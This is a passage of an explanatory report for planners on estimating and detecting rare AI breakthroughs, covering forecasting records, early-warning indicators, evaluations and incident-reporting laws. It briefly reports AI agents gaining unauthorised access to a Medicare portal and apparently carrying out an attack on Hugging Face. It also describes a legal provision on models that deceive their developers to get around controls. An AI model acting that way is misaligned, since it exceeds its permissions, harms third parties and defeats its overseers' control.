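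Ignoring strange claims would be a mistake. Prions and the superconductor of 1987 contradicted accepted science, and both turned out to be real. A planner can keep an extraordinary claim on the list, mark it as unconfirmed and pay independent laboratories to repeat the work before changing any expensive plan. For a claim about an AI model, repeating the work may take only days if the developer gives outsiders access.

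## Estimating the probability of a rare development

A planner with a list of thirty possible surprises cannot prepare equally for all of them, and which to prioritize depends partly on how likely each one is. Planners have five main methods for estimating these probabilities, but all five work poorly for events that have never happened.

### Five methods

| Method | What it needs | When it fails |
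|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Comparable past cases | The new case differs from them in a way that matters |
| Trend extrapolation | A measure with a regular history | The trend bends, or the event lies far outside the data |
| Expert survey | Knowledgeable people and clear questions | Respondents guess, or read the question differently |
| Forecasting tournament | Questions with answers soon enough to reward accuracy | The answer comes decades later |
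| Conditional steps | A full account of how the event could happen | The account omits a route, or misjudges how the steps depend on each other |

Historically, an average technological trend has had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large jump each year. This base rate is a reasonable starting point when a planner knows nothing else about a technology, but a different way of counting can change it tenfold. Extrapolation has a similar weakness. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a minute risk of extinction. That trend line would describe today's AI, but the worry is about future systems.

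Surveys can go wrong through their wording alone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey (LEAP) of computer scientists, economists, technologists, the general public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. One question asked what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The organisers first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, but promised a correction after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected. The commenter also suspected that the answers were not probabilities at all. For example, an expert who is certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" would write 30, even if she sees no chance of "rapid" being the most popular choice.

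Breaking an event into conditional steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect. Suppose a planner wants the probability that AI finds a fast way to factor large numbers within five years, while much of the world still uses codes that it would break. A fast method has to exist, AI has to find it, and the discovery has to come before organisations replace their encryption. With invented probabilities of 10, 5 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, the answer is

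0.10 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.003,

or 0.3 percent. A sceptical colleague might choose 1, 1 and 40 percent, and a worried one 30, 20 and 80. Their answers are 0.004 percent and 4.8 percent, which differ by a factor of 1,200.

The planner then has to combine the two estimates. Their simple average is 2.4 percent, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is only 0.14 percent. Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that simple averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. In the forum discussion, a reader thought the essay far too confident about the geometric mean, and Bates accepted that there was a reasonable argument for simple averages too. For a spending decision, the simple average seems right. If the two colleagues are equally likely to be correct, the event has a 2.4 percent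 chance of happening, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the more worried colleague is correct.

A chain of steps also covers only one route to an outcome. A quantum computer could break the same codes, so the codes are more likely to fail than AI is to find a factoring method. And a sceptic can make almost any development look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and forgetting that success at one step usually makes success at the next more likely.

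### How forecasts of AI turned out

The largest test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One of these concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent probability, and experts 8.6 percent.

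| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models led to all of them. The superforecasters' error is therefore better described as one large mistake than as four. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four outcomes would happen, but that calculation assumes independence.

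They were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

Later forecasts of AI were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so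 GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had. That makes the leap look smaller, but the forecast was still too low, because the Institute will resolve the question with a score of at least 33 percent.

Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, which could take years, but AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.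 Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to one from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. Someone who sees the first rise and expects later ones to be two points as well will badly underestimate them.

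*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a more general explanation of forecasters' errors. Good forecasters usually start with a base rate and adjust it a little for present circumstances. This works well for elections and wars, but in AI it may have done worse than reasoning from the big idea that models keep improving predictably as developers use more computing power. Other specialists think forecasters just had one run of correlated bad luck, and that their errors should shrink.

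Each new forecast that misses in the same direction makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. But adopting a big idea because it has just succeeded is also risky, since 2022 had other big ideas that few people now remember.

### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

An older survey, which asked AI experts to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, did much better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded their median predictions against what happened and judged them "just right" overall. The grading was subjective, since it is often hard to decide when AI first reached a milestone.

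The 421 people who took a survey on AI in 2025 also forecast fairly well, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, they expected 88 percent and the best model reached 80.9. The respondents were not a typical group, since most had some background in AI and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

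Their forecasts of AI's effects were worse. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it did. But they expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did. Planners can't predict how the public will react to a breakthrough from a forecast of benchmark scores alone.

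Some predictions clearly overestimated the pace of progress. *2025 in AI predictions* graded as false a prediction that AI would score 75 percent by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The best score was 37.2 percent. Leaders of AI companies also tended to expect developments too soon, though Todd thinks that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

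*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, is a milder case. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. At that rate, a development the scenario places 18 months ahead would take 20 to 26 months. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, also accepts that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, projecting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

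### Experts who disagree about timelines

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive still differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

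These dates are much later than those common in AI companies, partly because the definitions of AGI differ. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the valuable tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could overturn many governments' plans well before it met that standard.

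In the 2022 tournament, the Institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risks. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. A planner therefore can't use the record so far to rule out either camp.

A planner can ask each side what evidence would change its mind. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how fast AI research would accelerate, and how society would change, if certain hypothetical events happened first. Answers to such questions may reflect correlation rather than cause. For example, forecasters may think a serious AI accident is more likely if a government passes a strict AI law, but only because governments pass such laws when danger is already growing.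 The law itself might still reduce the risk.

AI systems can now answer questions like these cheaply and in large numbers. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. These results don't solve the planner's problem, however. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the best AI forecasters underestimated AI progress too. When the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

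### When the argument behind a small number is wrong

An analyst who reports that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance has assumed that the analysis contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

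The analyst has supplied only the first of these four terms. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and that if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The full probability is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possible mistake. Even a perfect recalculation that cut the analyst's one in a million to one in a billion would leave the total at about ten in a million.

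A 1 percent chance of serious error is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error.

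The analysis did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions, many of them more energetic, had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. But if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and estimated the risk at less than 1 in a trillion per year. The mistake turned out to be harmless, but the physicists did not know that when they approved the collider.

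*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist claimed a probability of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure as an overall probability.

Doubt about an argument can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a million can rise much further than it can fall. A harder problem is that nobody knows how likely the disaster would be if the argument failed. Changing that figure in the example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the answer from 11 in a million to about 1,000 in a million, so the formula is more useful for showing that an estimate is falsely precise than for producing a better one.

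The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, both are wrong in only 1 case in 10,000, and the total probability in the original example falls to about 1.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk objectively and another argue that it is real, with each criticising the other's work. A second evaluation of an AI system by outsiders would help much less if they used the developer's tests, because both evaluations could miss the same ability.

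An argument about AI probably has much more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so the correction matters for larger probabilities too. For example, a superforecaster in 2022 might have put the chance of an Olympiad gold medal at 2.3 percent by assuming that AI would improve at its earlier pace. If he had allowed a 10 percent chance that this assumption was badly wrong, and a 50 percent chance of a gold medal in that case, his estimate would have risen to about 7 percent.

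### Why rare forecasts are hard to check

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. For common events, a few dozen forecasts are enough to expose a bad forecaster. Now suppose she gives each of 50 independent events a 1 percent chance. If she is right, the probability that none of them happens is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If the true chance of each is 3 percent, it is

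0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

So if the forecaster's estimates are right, it is quite likely that none of the events will have happened, but that result would not be unusual even if she had underestimated every risk threefold. About 100 independent cases without an occurrence would make a true rate of 3 percent implausible by the usual statistical standard, and about 3,000 would do the same for a rate of 1 in 1,000. AI forecasters will not get 3,000 independent cases, because most of their questions depend on how fast the same few companies' models improve. Fifty such questions may contain little more information than five independent ones.

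Forecasters can also earn good average scores by assuming that unlikely events won't happen. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A ministry that always predicted no change would usually be right, but it would never warn of a rare development.

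*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty in tournaments about extreme risks, where feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome. As a partial check, Ord and colleagues suggest testing whether the method behind an estimate also correctly predicts smaller, more frequent disasters. For example, a method that gives a 1 percent chance of an AI-run attack shutting down a national power grid should also predict how often such attacks shut down a single company. Nobody should trust its estimate for the grid if it gets those smaller attacks wrong. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, though the largest attacks may have different causes.

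### Whether to use numbers at all

Given this record, some critics think explicit probabilities do more harm than good, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path because it is a purely physical system, and insurers can count thousands of past accidents. A forecaster has neither a physical model nor a record of past cases when estimating the probability of a unique event that depends on what people and institutions will do. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting figure "pseudo-quantification". A minister who reads "2 percent" cannot tell whether it came from a calculation or a hunch, and may move money away from dangers supported by much better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are compatible with a wide range of risk estimates and helpful on balance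 even if the risk is negligible.

The other side replies that the decision has to be made anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Choosing to do nothing also relies on a guess about the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $2 billion. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is more than 0.5 percent. A minister who rejects it on those grounds is implicitly treating the probability as lower than that.

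Numerical estimates can also be proved wrong. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent estimate for a gold medal was poor, but we can measure how poor because they gave a number instead of calling it "a remote prospect". If the figures are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

The two sides disagree most about very small probabilities of enormous losses. Someone can always imagine a worse disaster, so avoiding every such risk would mean forbidding almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that this objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt those claims.

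For most entries on a planner's list the dispute matters less, because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above a threshold. If every serious estimate of the probability of the $2 billion loss falls between 1 and 5 percent, the safeguard is worth buying. If the estimates run from 0.004 to 4.8 percent, as in the encryption example, their average depends almost entirely on how much weight the highest estimate gets. The planner should then show the minister the whole range, with the reasons behind each end, and use decision methods that do not need a single probability.

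## Detecting an AI breakthrough early

The two colleagues who disagreed about encryption can decide now which indicators would raise their estimates, and start looking for them, without settling their argument first.

### Choosing indicators

A good indicator is observable by outsiders, specific to one development, early enough for someone to act on, and hard for the people behind the development to hide. Few indicators do well on all four. The table lists indicators for one possible breakthrough, a discovery that lets developers build frontier models with far less computing power.

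| Possible indicator | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| News reports of an AI breakthrough | Easy to observe | They fit many developments, including imaginary ones |
| The price of using a model with a given ability halves in a month | Public, and hard to hide | The seller may simply be accepting a loss |
| Major developers cancel orders for chips | Expensive to fake | A recession would have the same effect |
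| An independent team matches a recent frontier model with a hundredth of the computing power | Points to this development and little else | By then the discovery has already spread |

Indicators of an AI breakthrough tend to be vague at first and more specific later, so a planner usually needs both early and late ones. For example, a fall in prices is a reason to investigate further, while an independent team's success in reproducing the result is close to proof of a breakthrough.

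How early is early enough depends on how long the response takes. Suppose a bank needs three years to replace encryption based on numbers 2,048 bits long, and the longest such number that anyone can factor grows by 100 bits a year. To have three years' notice, the bank needs an alarm at

2,048 − 3 × 100 = 1,748 bits.

But progress often stays faster after a jump, as it did with superconductors. If a new method triples the pace, an alarm at 1,748 bits gives only one year's notice. To get three years' notice, the bank should have chosen 2,048 − 3 × 300 = 1,148 bits. The planner should write down the threshold beforehand, along with who checks it and how often. Otherwise, people who dislike the news can argue that the result falls just short of what they had in mind.

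### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a development has a 2 percent chance of arriving in any given year. Its indicator fires in 80 percent of the years when the development is really coming, and in 10 percent of the years when it is not. In 1,000 such years the development comes 20 times, and the indicator catches 16 of them. It also fires in 98 of the other 980 years. The chance of a real event behind an alarm is therefore

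(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percent. A minister who hears that the indicator catches 80 percent of cases could easily take an alarm to mean an 80 percent chance.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability sevenfold. If it doesn't go off, the probability falls from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent.

A second indicator helps a good deal if it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent. Over the same 1,000 years, both indicators fire in 12.8 of the 20 real cases and in only 9.8 of the other 980 years.

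| When the planner raises an alarm | Real events caught | Alarms with a real event behind them |
|---|---|---|
| When the single indicator fires | 80% | 14% |
| When both indicators fire | 64% | 57% |
| When either indicator fires | 96% | 9% |

The best rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If responding to an alarm takes a few phone calls, the planner can respond whenever either indicator fires. If it means closing a port, they should probably wait for both.

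These results depend heavily on the assumed 2 percent yearly chance. The historical average for a large, robust jump in a single trend is only 0.1 percent a year. Starting from that figure, one alarm raises the probability to 0.8 percent and two raise it to 6 percent. The results depend just as much on the indicators being independent. Two benchmark scores can both rise because their questions have leaked into the training data. If the second indicator fires in half of the first one's false alarms instead of a tenth, the probability after two alarms falls from 57 percent to about 21 percent. A benchmark score and a record of chip orders would be a better pair, because they are unlikely to give false alarms for the same reason.

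A planner with thirty candidates, each with one such indicator, should expect about three false alarms a year and one real alarm every two years. This workload is manageable if staff first do a quick check on each alarm, but staff who expect every alarm to be real will soon start ignoring them.

Nobody can measure the 80 percent detection rate for a development that has never happened. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because the planner can work out how often the indicator would have fired in past years. But an indicator with a 10 percent annual false-alarm rate has a 35 percent chance of producing no false alarms in ten years, so a clean ten-year record is only weak evidence of a lower rate.

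### Publications and tests

Scientific papers and patents are the cheapest source of warning, and they showed China's progress before DeepSeek launched R1. They are of little use if the people who read them never meet the planners. *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), a chapter of the National Academies' study of US Army research, reports no substantive evidence that the Army integrated its planning for 2040 with the work of its scientists. One programme brought scientists into war games but took its scenarios from senior commanders. Another produced reports that scientists generally could not get. The Army's Mad Scientist Initiative works openly with universities and companies but has no route for turning its ideas into projects.

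The committee proposes a shared store of insights from soldiers, contractors and researchers, which staff could also search for signs of a surprising technology. This would help them spot developments that somebody in the Army already knows about, but they would still have to decide which entries should count as an alarm.

Capability evaluations are more direct. The UK AI Security Institute and METR test frontier models, and New York is setting up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems independently. But evaluators mostly find the abilities they look for. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a released model appears.

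Their proposals covered only general-purpose models, and they thought other rules would suit dangerous narrow models better. As an example, they cited a drug-discovery system that generated more than 40,000 candidates when researchers asked it for toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. An office that follows only the famous chatbots would miss a breakthrough in a system like that.

Every test also has a ceiling, which is why METR warned against relying on its estimates of time horizons above 16 hours. Once a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, its score can hardly rise, however much the model improves. Suppose a test includes ten very long tasks. One model completes 80 percent of such tasks on average, and a much better one completes 95 percent. The weaker model has a 38 percent chance of completing nine or ten, which is what the stronger one usually does. If a planner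 had chosen a time horizon of 32 hours as an indicator, this test could not reliably show whether a model had reached it.

Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because someone has to measure how long they take a skilled human. Having one person attempt each of fifty 128-hour tasks would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, frontier models will go from 16 hours to 128 in a year. Evaluators therefore have to start on the next test well before models outgrow the current one, and someone has to pay for it before the need is obvious.

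### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders learn about a released model by using it. They can't do that when only the developer's staff have access, and there are no prices or customer complaints to learn from either. They may notice that the company has bought more chips or electricity, but they learn little from this about how the company is using the chips. They often depend on employees who are willing to talk. California's law on frontier models protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

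The gap between internal and public models can be large. If a company's internal model is six months ahead of its latest release, and time horizons double every four months, the internal model's time horizon is nearly three times as long as that of the model outsiders can test. This gap makes an intelligence explosion especially hard to detect, since a developer would use its best models for AI research before selling them. Even testers a company invites in may not be free to publish everything they see, as with METR's study at Anthropic.

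Reports published when a model is released come too late to detect a breakthrough early. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new state law, will require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers will have to include summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. But the Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the report. Developers may also redact trade secrets, though they must describe and justify what they leave out.

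Large developers must also send the state a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. Current guidance allows 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a company assessed a dangerous new ability on January 1, 2027, its summary would be due 119 days later, on April 30. The frontier could have advanced by a whole doubling in that time. Still, this is one of the few regular ways a government will learn about models that nobody outside the company has seen.

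### What the law requires developers to report

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting. As of December 2026, only California's is in force, and the other two take effect at the beginning of 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones).

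| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

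Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's law and adds independent audits of developers' compliance. In the EU, a voluntary 2025 code of practice sets reporting deadlines for its signatories, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also requires the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. The state opened its portal for developers on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers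 have to register by January 1.

These laws cover accidents, so they would often give no warning of a breakthrough. In New York, an event usually counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or loss of control over the model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the Act defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such deception.

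A company whose model discovered a fast factoring method would have no duty to report it within 72 hours, even though the legislature justified incident reports partly as a way to monitor dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

The Act applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a discovery cut the computing power needed for a given ability a hundredfold, a model that would have taken 10²⁷ calculations would take 10²⁵, and its developer could fall outside the law. The threshold could therefore miss the breakthrough that would do most to spread frontier capabilities. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ and requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet it. The Commission can thus learn about a model before it is finished, though the notice is about computing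 power rather than what the model can do.

New York can fine developers with annual revenue above $500 million up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these fines don't apply to them. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may share them with other government bodies, and from 2028 it will publish anonymised annual totals. A hospital or foreign ministry that wants to use the reports as an indicator will mostly have to wait for those totals.

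Congress could still change the state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, says there was no comprehensive federal legislation as of December 2. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November one of the bill's sponsors released an outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force. A planner who intends to rely on New York's reports should follow the bill.

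### How long the news took in two cases

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later depending on the exact day, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days after that, on September 10. If OpenAI had been required to report the access within 72 hours of learning of it, the government would have known 47 to 77 days after the event instead of 84. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time OpenAI took to find out.

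News of the attack on Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models, travelled much faster. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on July 16, five days after it began. The attack could have passed for an ordinary break-in until July 20, when OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. For someone watching for new AI capabilities, that finding was more important than the disclosure, and it came nine days after the attack began.

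Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, but they suggest that a victim who notices an intrusion and speaks up can warn others sooner than the developer does. Delay also makes the evidence out of date. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 60 percent in 84 days, so by September the access in June was a poor guide to what the newest models could do.

A similar case in 2027 might not reach New York's office. An intrusion that caused no deaths, injuries or enormous damage would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had also deceived their developer in the way the Act describes.

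### AI as a warning tool

AI itself could help planners watch for surprises. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed recent research and interviewed officials, academics and people in industry for *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report from the UK's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. They found no AI system that could consistently predict geopolitical crises with high accuracy. The capabilities of existing tools varied with the time horizon.

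| What the tool estimates | How far ahead |
|---|---|
| How unstable a country is | Years |
| The outcome of an expected event, such as an election | Months |
| Where an event will happen | Days to weeks |

The long-range scores were often too obvious to be useful to policymakers, who already knew, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

Balakrishnan and colleagues give two main reasons for the poor results. First, wars and coups are rare, so most datasets on them contain a few dozen to a few hundred cases, while a good model might need tens of thousands. Weather forecasters have an easier task because even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which they know well. Second, crises can depend on one person's impulse. No model would have had data on the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring.

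They see more promise in using AI to follow risk indicators across far more data and to work out quickly what might happen after a shock. They compare this to tracking the tinder and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike the match.

The report is from April 2025, and AI forecasters have improved since, as the Metaculus Cup showed. But entrants in such contests answer questions that someone else thought to ask. The report also deals with wars and coups, which are more common than AI breakthroughs. Papers, benchmark scores and prices are already digital, though, so AI may be more useful for tracking indicators of AI progress than the intentions of a head of state.

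Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, is more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, 2026), he argues that governments often lack the data they would need to avoid surprise. Rivals hide or falsify some of it, and secrecy rules and other laws keep analysts from using some of the rest. He expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts but not to eliminate strategic surprise.

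Brenner's essay *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. For 38 days the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks an AI system trained only on past events would tend to make the same mistake.

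Brenner's example supports his point about missing data better than his point about machines, because human analysts made the mistake. A computer could at least have flagged that the photographs were 38 days old. The useful comparison is between analysts with AI and analysts without it, and Brenner wants governments to adopt AI quickly. His argument is stronger against leaving the judgement to a machine than against giving analysts AI to work with.

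He also warns that if rival AI systems inside a government came to agree, surprise would become more likely. The false-alarm calculation helps explain why. Three models trained on much the same data are not three independent indicators, so an official who treats their agreement as strong confirmation will be too confident.

Deliberate falsification makes AI breakthroughs harder to detect early. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese forces learn to disguise vehicles from an enemy's image-recognition software and to feed it false data. A rival could similarly mislead a system that searches for AI breakthroughs, for instance with fake papers or inflated test scores. Results that an independent laboratory has repeated are much harder to fake.

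The most realistic use of AI is probably to screen papers before a person reads them. Suppose a model screens 100,000 papers a year, of which ten matter. If it catches eight of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it passes on about 1,008 papers. Fewer than one in a hundred of these matters, but one well-informed person could check them all at a rate of about four per working day.

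## Turning a warning into a decision

An analyst who finds the one paper that matters still has to get somebody to act on it. In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts argues that warnings usually fail at this step. He studied Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, among other cases, and concluded that the attacks came as a surprise because political leaders did not believe the warnings their intelligence services gave them.

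### Why leaders do not act

Leaders often have good reason to doubt a warning. Most alarms about rare events are false, so an official who ignores them will usually be right. Suppose a minister receives seven warnings, each with a 14 percent chance of being correct, and each response costs $50 million. If she responds to all seven, she will spend $350 million to be ready for, on average, one real event. The spending is worthwhile if being ready prevents a $2 billion loss. But six times out of seven the public will see only $50 million wasted, and her critics will remember it when the next warning comes.

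Divided responsibility makes it easier to wait. If three ministries could each respond to a warning, each can leave it to the other two, and the warning can go unanswered without anyone deciding to ignore it.

A leader may also believe that the event cannot happen yet, because a necessary condition is missing. This belief is especially dangerous because it gives people a reason to explain away all other evidence.

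### Israel in 1973

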